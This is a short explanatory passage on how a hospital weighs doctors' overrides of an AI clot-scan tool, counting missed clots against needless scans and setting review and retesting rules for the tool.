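A hospital would be wrong to stop its doctors from overriding the AI just because only 94 of their 398 overrides were right. Missing one clot is as bad as doing 50 needless scans. The doctors ordered 314 extra scans, which found 14 clots and were needless in the other 300 cases, so these overrides did more good than harm. The doctors also skipped 84 scans. A larger share of these overrides were right, but they did more harm than good, because they avoided only 80 needless scans and missed 4 clots, which is as bad as 200 needless scans.

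Four missed clots are too few to base a permanent rule on, so the hospital first reads those patients' notes. In the meantime, doctors can still order a scan that the tool advises against, but need a colleague's agreement to skip one that it recommends. The hospital repeats the silent test after every major software update and whenever the mix of patients changes.
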